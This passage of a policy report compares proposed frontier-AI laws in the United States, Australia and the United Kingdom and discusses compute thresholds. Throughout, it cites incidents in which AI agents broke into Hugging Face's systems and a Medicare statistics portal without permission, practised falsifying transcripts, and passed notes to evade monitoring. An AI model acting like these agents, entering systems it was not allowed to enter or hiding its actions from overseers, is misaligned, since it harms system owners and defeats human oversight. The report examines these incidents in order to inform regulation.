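### Why the threshold is so high

A high threshold limits the government's power to block products. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a safety law must deal with dangerous models without letting officials shut down a model because they dislike its developer or its output. It calls for a threshold that is "as clear-cut and black-and-white as possible" and for the government to have to prove its case to a judge.

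According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's order, which seems designed to prevent a repeat.

This is a good argument for a high threshold before the government blocks a product, because blocking can cut off every customer at once. It is a much weaker argument for a high threshold before a developer has to test a model or report an incident, because neither requirement gives officials the power to stop anything. A law could require reports of every suspected break-in and still allow blocking only in catastrophes.

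The threshold is also open to dispute. Although one billion dollars is an exact figure, a judge would have to decide how likely such a loss was and how soon it might happen, and experts would disagree about both. It is usually easier to show, from logs and the owner's testimony, that an agent ran commands on a server without permission. Congress could therefore set a much lower threshold and still limit officials' discretion, if the remedy were milder, such as an order to keep the model offline until the developer has fixed the fault.

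The Cato Institute also suggests using liability. Employers normally have to pay for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, but the institute says this rule does not cover AI agents, including internal ones like those that attacked Hugging Face. If Congress extended the rule to AI agents, victims could sue over losses of any size, but small losses would produce small damages. An agency might recover the cost of investigating a break-in and repairing an old portal without giving a large developer much reason to change.

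### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025. It has not become law. The size of a model's training run would determine whether the act applied, so the government could test a model before it had harmed anyone.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model, even as an open-source release, unless they complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set maximum fines per violation.

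The programme would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* lists loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior" among these incidents, but does not name unauthorized access. The department could still decide that an agent which breaks into a portal during ordinary research shows an early form of loss of control. The bill is more specific about jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. Tests for jailbreaks address misuse, so they would not show what an agent does when a website blocks an innocent request.

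Its main sanction, a ban on deployment, also has little effect on models that developers keep for themselves. In the two cases, the ban could have affected only GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model in the Hugging Face attack, and only if its training exceeded the threshold.

Daniel Ho of Stanford University has said that testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough", and wants developers to report incidents as well. The bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but no ongoing system for reporting incidents. It also asks the department to propose continuous monitoring of hardware and computing use. This monitoring would help officials find a large training run but would probably miss a break-in by a single agent, as would New Mexico's proposed rule for data centres.

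### Bills based on incident reports

A bipartisan group of House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill combines incident reports with independent audits and risk-management plans. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control even when nobody is hurt, so the definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

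Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. But the act limits early intervention in a similar way. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks and supports the act, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

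The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The office of his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

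Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would set a deadline of seven days after discovery for reporting incidents. The Medicare break-in probably would not have been reportable. Moran's announcement, in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, covers "unauthorized access" only to a model's weights. It also covers models that try to evade human oversight. The Hugging Face agents arguably did that when they practised falsifying transcripts, but the Medicare agent got around the portal's restrictions, not OpenAI's. If the break-in had been reportable, the deadline would have been 19 August, 22 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

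Representative Ted Lieu's bill of July 2026 would require developers to report technical incidents or faults to the government. They would also need a formal response plan, with measures that could range from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. This bill seems to have the broadest trigger of all the bills. A plan with several steps also gives staff options between ignoring an alarm and shutting everything down.

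The table shows how each proposal would probably have applied if it had been in force and had covered the models involved.

| Proposal | Trigger | Hugging Face attack | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, blocking | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Probably not blocked | Not blocked |
| Anthropic's draft, reporting | Critical safety incident, perhaps as California defines it | Unclear | Probably not reportable |
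| Hawley-Blumenthal | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Tests, but no incident report | Tests, but no incident report |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting | Critical safety incident, including loss of control without injury | Probably reportable | Unclear |
| Moran | Evasion of oversight, theft of weights or dangerous capabilities | Arguably reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Lieu | Technical incident or fault | Probably reportable | Probably reportable |

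Newer proposals are less specific or address a different problem. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, The News International reports. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published an outline that would rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* points out that this agency's standards are usually voluntary. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would have covered either break-in only if it defined superintelligence broadly enough to include the models of mid-2026.

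### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

The administration has relied on voluntary measures. A 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary federal review of up to 30 days before a model's public release, according to fn-post's blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026). The order also directs the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking skills. The benchmarks measure capability, and the review would not have covered the non-public Medicare model. Some of the president's allies thought even these measures went too far, and in May the White House cancelled a planned signing after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly intervened.

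Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. The companies promise controls during training and deployment to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the accord, an internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

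On paper, this covers both cases, because it includes training, names the behaviour and sets no minimum level of harm. However, its standard is what somebody intended, not what the system's owner permitted, so a company could say it intended its agent to collect data by any route that worked. The four layers also don't include telling the owner about a break-in.

The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A customer or a victim therefore has no obvious way to check whether a company has kept its promise. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops, and the sentence on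 hacking would be a reasonable place to start.

### The case against binding rules

The White House mainly argues that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, Biometric Update reports. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". The accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

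Critics respond that a voluntary system protects the public only as well as its least careful member. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that one company's failure to comply could endanger everyone, and that compliance should be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Casar likewise said that laws are better than blog posts.

The argument about China is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a duty to keep logs and report break-ins, though such a duty still requires computing power and staff time. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so that American safeguards don't give China the lead.

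Democrats won the November midterm elections decisively, but the Cato Institute expects that any bill will still have to survive Trump's veto, and thinks a narrow bill has the best chance. This favours the current proposals' thresholds for catastrophic harm, although a bill that required only incident reports would also be narrow.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

In June Amodei had already said that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, says they would apply only to frontier companies:

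- Developers would assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, in a system resembling bank supervision.
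- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build later frontier models, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay proposes no values.

The first principle would have helped most in the Medicare case, because it applies to internal use and requires the developer to examine its monitoring before the agent starts work. Whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in depends on what "serious" means.

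These principles go further than the draft Anthropic had circulated six weeks earlier. Their standard of "unacceptable risk" could include frequent small break-ins, which the draft's standard of imminent catastrophe does not. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says regulators would act through "a defined administrative process", whereas the draft requires a judge. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on, but the draft would override some state rules. Anthropic may have changed its position between the two, so lawmakers should ask which version it now supports.

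Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would have much effect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and that the major developers already test their models. His objection applies more to a report whose contents the company chooses than to a behaviour test with a fixed pass mark, which the company can fail.

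Anthropic would be regulated under its own draft, and two of the draft's provisions suit the company. None of the break-ins by its Claude models came near the blocking threshold, and the government would need a judge's order to repeat the June suspension. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims that the outside evaluators would come from organizations with close ties to Anthropic. The draft's rule on fees would not exclude evaluators with other financial or personal ties, so Congress would have to add rules on those.

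The draft would also require Anthropic to accept tests and regular outside reviews, and Bullock said it offered "more than other frontier labs have done". Congress could adopt those duties but write its own definition of a reportable incident that includes suspected access to someone else's system, regardless of the damage.

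## Proposed regulators in Australia and the United Kingdom

In November 2026 the Australian government and a committee of the British House of Commons each proposed a new regulator for frontier AI. The Australian government has promised to legislate, whereas the British committee's recommendations do not bind ministers. Most of the companies the two countries want to regulate have their headquarters abroad, a difficulty that California does not face.

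### Australia's six obligations

As recently as December 2025, Australia had decided against a law of this kind. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the country's National AI Plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory controls on high-risk AI and relied on existing privacy, consumer and workplace laws. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the decision. Because AI has such varied uses, she preferred to look for gaps in existing law first. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules. After the Medicare break-in, lawyers were unsure whether the existing offences applied, which is the kind of gap Selvadurai had in mind.

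Government policy had begun to change before ministers knew about the break-in. In July 2026 they put a legal duty of care on their list of AI safety priorities, as GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported. On 10 November they went much further and announced mandatory protections for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six obligations. Companies would have to:

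- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment
- look for serious risks from their models and manage them
- let independent evaluators examine the models
- tell the Australian government about incidents rapidly
- publish a framework for safety and security and keep it current
- adapt when the standards and rules change with the technology.

The first obligation applies to development, so it would cover a non-public model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The EU's AI Act leaves room for dispute about whether it covers such models.

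None of the six mentions unauthorized access, behaviour tests or monitoring. A regulator could require tests and monitoring to manage a serious risk, but only if the law defines "serious" broadly enough. Albanese has described the direct implications of the Medicare break-in as minor. If such implications did not count as serious under the law, a developer could leave agents that do ordinary research out of its risk assessment. When reporters asked him whether the June break-in would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

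The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The 2025 plan gave it an advisory role without statutory powers and A$30 million (roughly US$20 million). At the cost per run in AISI's December capability test, that would pay for one to four tests of 30,000 runs each. The institute would therefore need to receive much more money, charge developers a fee, or share results with other countries' testers.

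### What Australia has decided

On the same day, the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the Medicare incident. Several are only to "consider" or "explore" a measure, so accepting them commits the government to very little. The table separates the firm plans from the rest.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can enforce significant penalties | The government has announced it and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 |
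| The six obligations | The government has announced them but set no thresholds, definitions or start date |
| A fixed deadline for incident reports | The government has agreed to consider one; its announcement says only "rapidly" |
| Protection for companies that report | The government has agreed to explore it |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | The government has agreed to consider it among other options |
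| Outside evaluators working inside developers | A parliamentary committee recommends them |

The government has not released the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Richard Marles said the unpublished report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections", Information Age reported. Outsiders can't check this claim, though they have good reason to want to, since Services Australia failed to notice the break-in.

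The parliamentary inquiry that questioned OpenAI had sent the prime minister a letter with its early advice on 12 October. Piper Alderman found that each of the six obligations, including the one on independent evaluation, matches a recommendation in that letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If ministers did influence the text, the match is weaker evidence of support from outside the government.

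The inquiry's final report followed in November, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), it calls for active risk monitoring, clear reporting deadlines and independent auditing. It also proposes placing evaluators inside developers, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Unlike testers who receive only a finished model, these evaluators could have read OpenAI's June alarms as they came in.

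### Incident reports and protection for companies that file them

The rapid review suggests deadlines for reporting "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This phrase is much broader than the definition in the American state laws. An agent entering a statistics portal without harming anyone would fit either part of the Australian phrase. The failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would probably also count as misaligned behaviour.

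Even a broad duty achieves little unless someone independent investigates what companies report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, uses the Hugging Face attack to show where existing rules fall short. Californian officials said the attack did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Australia's six obligations don't include one either. They provide for evaluating models, but not for establishing why staff let a particular run continue.

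The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities may use what a company tells them. A prompt report helps the victim but can give a prosecutor evidence against the company that files it. OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare break-in when no such offence was in force, and the threat of prosecution could make the next developer slower to report.

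The inquiry seems to have widened this idea between October and November. Its letter covered information that developers disclose voluntarily. Under its final report, regulators also could not base penalties on information that companies must by law give certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity. Regulators could still impose penalties based on what they found in their own investigations.

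How far this protection would shield a developer depends on what evidence exists outside its report. A victim's server logs may show that an agent ran commands without permission, so the regulator could prove the break-in without the report. But only the developer's records would show that its staff had seen an alarm and dismissed it, so the regulator would need a separate power to demand those records. The protection should not excuse a late or false report. Without these limits, a company could disclose everything on the first day and leave the regulator with almost no usable evidence.

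### The possible offence of failing to prevent harm

The review gives two options for criminal law, and the government could adopt either or both. One would punish "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other would make a developer liable for its model's "harmful conduct" if the developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm.

If a developer ignored a legal duty to monitor its agents for a year but they harmed nobody, it could be guilty of non-compliance but not of failing to prevent harm. If one of the agents then deleted a hospital's records, the developer could be guilty of both offences. A developer that had followed every standard would have a strong defence to either charge, even after serious harm.

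The Medicare case shows why "harmful conduct" would need a definition. The agent copied aggregate statistics and technical files, which may not count as harm. Services Australia still had to investigate, and it could not safely keep using credentials that the agent had retrieved. If these consequences counted as harm, the offence would cover most break-ins.

"Reasonable steps" also needs a definition, and the regulator's standards could provide one. For example, a standard might require developers to check isolation before each run and to test their monitoring with planted violations. A court would then have a firmer basis for its decision than competing experts' opinions of what a careful developer does.

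The review's wording also leaves open who must prove that an AI developer's steps were reasonable. Under a similar Australian offence, in force since 2024, a company whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials must prove that it had adequate procedures. Putting the burden on the AI developer would make sense because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, but it is a heavy burden for a criminal trial when nobody can yet build a reliably closed test environment.

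The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But the offence in the review refers only to the company, which a court can't imprison. A conviction would probably lead to another fine, though it would also damage the company's reputation. Piper Alderman lists liability for directors and senior officers among the questions the government has yet to settle.

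### Why British MPs want a separate regulator

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, six of which directly concern testing and monitoring. The table uses the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The last column assumes that British law could have applied to the developer.

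| Gap | What Britain lacks | What a law might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| II. Model access | A legal power to obtain a model for testing | Officials could have tested OpenAI's research model without its consent |
| III. Verification | Independent checks of developers' safety claims | An outsider could have tested OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would catch a Medicare-style break-in |
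| IV. Containment | Adequate controls on training, testing and internal use | OpenAI might have had to prove that its environment was closed before it restarted tests on 7 July |
| V. Evidence before release | A compulsory safety assessment under independent scrutiny | AISI's full results on GPT-6 Astra might have come before its release, not 25 days after |
| VI. Incident reports | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | OpenAI might have had to report its agents' unauthorized internet access in May |
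| VII. Power to stop | Powers to halt unsafe development or use | A regulator could have stopped the ExploitGym tests |

Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns, so a regulator could not rely on insiders to report when a company misjudged a risk.

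AISI cannot fill these gaps because it depends on developers' consent. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee therefore wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the resulting requirements. For unauthorized access, ministers would have to set something like a maximum violation rate and answer to Parliament for it.

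Parliament could instead give AISI the legal powers, which would be quicker and keep scarce specialists in one place. The MPs want to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made AISI's work possible, and developers may be less open with a body that can punish them. A separate regulator would only partly protect that openness, because developers would know that AISI's findings could reach it. A better reason for separation is that AISI, if it had held enforcement powers, would have had to investigate itself after its own tests led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July.

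The committee also argues that people and businesses will adopt AI more widely if they trust it. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure measures what AI might contribute in total, not how much of the gain depends on a regulator. The claim that safety law would speed up adoption is plausible, but it needs separate evidence.

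The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session. By convention the government replies to a committee's report within about two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. Until Parliament passes a law, developers can refuse AISI access without breaking any rule on frontier AI.

### Penalties afterwards or a pause beforehand

Australia's possible offence would punish a company after harm has occurred. The British regulator could intervene earlier by pausing high-risk training and testing, delaying or prohibiting a model's deployment, or suspending a service whose risks the company cannot control. Australia's announcement does not include a power for its regulator to stop a training run, although the bill could add one.

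A regulator needs good information to use a power to pause effectively. If British law had required developers to report near misses within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to report its 27 June alarm by 30 June. The regulator could then have stopped the tests during the 11 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but only if it had understood what the alarm meant.

A regulator with this power will sometimes stop a safe training run. These mistakes will do less damage if its orders expire after a short period unless it produces evidence for extending them, and if it can pause one type of task without stopping all of a company's training. Anthropic did something similar when it closed its riskier training environments but kept others open.

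Criminal penalties need less day-to-day supervision, but they can discourage companies from looking for break-ins. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records that no law required it to search. If finding a break-in could lead to prosecution and not looking carried no penalty, a cautious company lawyer might advise against the search. A failure-to-prevent offence would therefore work badly without a duty to monitor, under which companies could be punished for failing to look.

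The two plans overlap in that the British MPs also want developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. They propose to criminalize the misuse of models, which would apply to a person who tells an agent to attack a hospital's computers but not to a developer whose agent breaks into them without being told to.

### Reaching developers abroad

Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside what the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls Britain's "jurisdictional reach". If a British regulator ordered a pause in a training run in Texas, it could not send inspectors to switch off the computers, so it would have to enforce the order by threatening something the developer wanted in Britain.

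Either country's most obvious threat to AI developers is exclusion from its market. Australia's plan covers companies that operate there, including OpenAI. A regulator could require such a company to meet its standards wherever it trains its models or stop selling to Australians. But a developer that earns only a small share of its revenue in Australia might decide to leave, and Australian businesses would then lose the service. The threat would not work against a company with no Australian operations, even if its agents broke into Australian servers.

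Criminal law can reach further, as Australia's existing computer offences apply to conduct abroad when the result occurs in Australia. A failure-to-prevent offence could apply in the same way, but it would still be difficult to collect a fine from a company without staff or assets in the country.

Australia's other source of leverage is land and energy for data centres. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the parliamentary inquiry recommends licences for such facilities and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. The training conditions would directly cover only runs in Australia. If they were much stricter than other countries' rules,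 developers could train elsewhere, and Australia would lose the investment and the leverage.

One of Britain's advantages is AISI's expertise. Developers have voluntarily given AISI their models, partly because its testers find problems that company staff miss. Customers in other countries might start asking for a favourable AISI result, and the committee hopes to turn this kind of testing into an export industry. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, so a regulator could question managers and inspect offices there, although DeepMind's parent company is American and much of its computing may be abroad.

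The Australian inquiry suggests that developers training models offshore could satisfy Australia's requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. A British or American tester would examine the model, and Australia would accept the result. This would save money and spare developers from repeating the same test in every country.

But the arrangement would depend on powers that the other institutes may not have. AISI has no legal right of access to models, so Australia could not rely on it to test one that the developer wanted to withhold. Australia would have to make the evaluation a condition of doing business there, and the developer would then have to give AISI access. If Britain gave its regulator a right of access, that would also strengthen Australia's system. The two governments would also have to agree on which tasks to test.

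In September 2026, Germany and other states called for binding tests. Countries that acted together would have more leverage than Australia or Britain alone, since a developer can leave one medium-sized market much more easily than ten. The British committee wants an international convention on AI safety and is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. A convention without those two countries would still let its members set common conditions for access to their markets, but it would not give inspectors the right to enter the places where most frontier models are trained.

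A government can suspend an AI service that runs on the developer's computers, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. For models with openly published weights, the regulator would therefore need evidence from testing before publication.

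## Which models the duty should cover

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The state laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so they may not cover most of that year's Claude models.

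A law can set its scope by training compute, company revenue, measured model capability, or the access an agent has while it works. Most existing rules start with compute. According to CSET, compute is appealing because it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and because a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, which can't afford the largest training runs.

### Estimating training compute

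The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only these active ones. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 17 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ FLOP at about 167 trillion.

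Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, but outsiders can sometimes make a rough estimate from the hardware. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming each GPU performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in less than 12 days, so Astra is very probably above the American threshold.

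Reinforcement learning makes the estimate less reliable, because the model generates much of its own training material. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks. At about two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the model on one trillion of those tokens adds 0.6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but it drops to 9.6 × 10²⁴ if generating the attempts doesn't count. A law that includes reinforcement learning should therefore specify whether it counts the compute used to generate attempts as well as the compute used to train on them.

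Compute also predicts capability less well when much of the improvement comes after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* compares several OpenAI models on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit based only on pre-training would have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

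Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on pre-training would become less effective if developers moved away from it. OpenAI seemed to do so with its flagship GPT-5, which Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The shift was temporary, and OpenAI's pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Compute is still informative, but a regulator can't assume that a model trained with more compute is more dangerous.

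A developer or user can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold counts training compute, and none attaches a duty to compute used afterwards. It gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but might need only 10²⁴ in one that can try repeatedly. In the Hugging Face case, the length of a run also affected behaviour, with OpenAI's agents more likely to use the forbidden message board the longer they worked.

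### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(*r*) years. If it falls threefold each year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. Both rates are assumptions, but even the slower one is fast compared with legislation. New York's act takes effect about a year after the governor first signed it, and at the slower rate the same capability would by then need a third of the compute.

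Distillation and the reuse of existing models widen the gap, because a developer can build on expensive earlier work without repeating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

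A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time, because developers keep spending more on training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a middle projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 range from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one.

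The two ways a compute threshold goes out of date call for opposite changes. Raising the threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable but exempts models that are as capable as those the law originally covered. Lowering it keeps up with more efficient training but covers many more models. For unauthorized access, keeping up with efficiency matters more, because an old government portal doesn't become harder to break into when the most advanced models improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers an alternative called "effective compute", which adjusts the raw compute figure for better training methods. Using it would first require measuring how much the methods have improved, and AI companies hold most of the evidence for that.

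### How many models exceed each line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) stated in February 2025 that no known model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. That month xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch's estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative, and McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 models suggests that this may be too high.

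When developers disclose too little, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A regulator can use outside estimates to choose which developers to question, but they are too imprecise to determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

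Few public estimates of compute exist for the closed models of 2026. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's December 2026 post in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below 10²⁶ and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it. Epoch's counts also leave out models that developers never announced, such as the research models behind some of the break-ins. A law based on compute therefore has to make developers report the figure, including for models they don't intend to release.

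### Capability levels

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model at the High level removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. A model at the Critical level can break into many well-protected systems unaided. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level on 1 September 2026.

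Capability is a more direct measure of the danger than compute, but using it as a legal trigger is circular, because the developer has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A company that tested little would have less evidence that the duty applied to it. Waiting for the test result before applying the duty can also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a capability test at the time. If the duty to isolate and monitor agents had begun only once a model reached the High level, it might have begun after the break-in.

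A law can reduce this problem by presuming that a new model has the capability until a well-isolated test shows otherwise. It would also need harder tests as models improve, because a test can't distinguish a model that gets a perfect score from a stronger successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss. They would not cross a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Developers can calculate perplexity without running a dangerous test or giving the model any tools. OpenAI saw major hacking abilities emerge once the logarithm of perplexity fell below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities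 for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which is where OpenAI's agents learned to leave each other notes. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability scores after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

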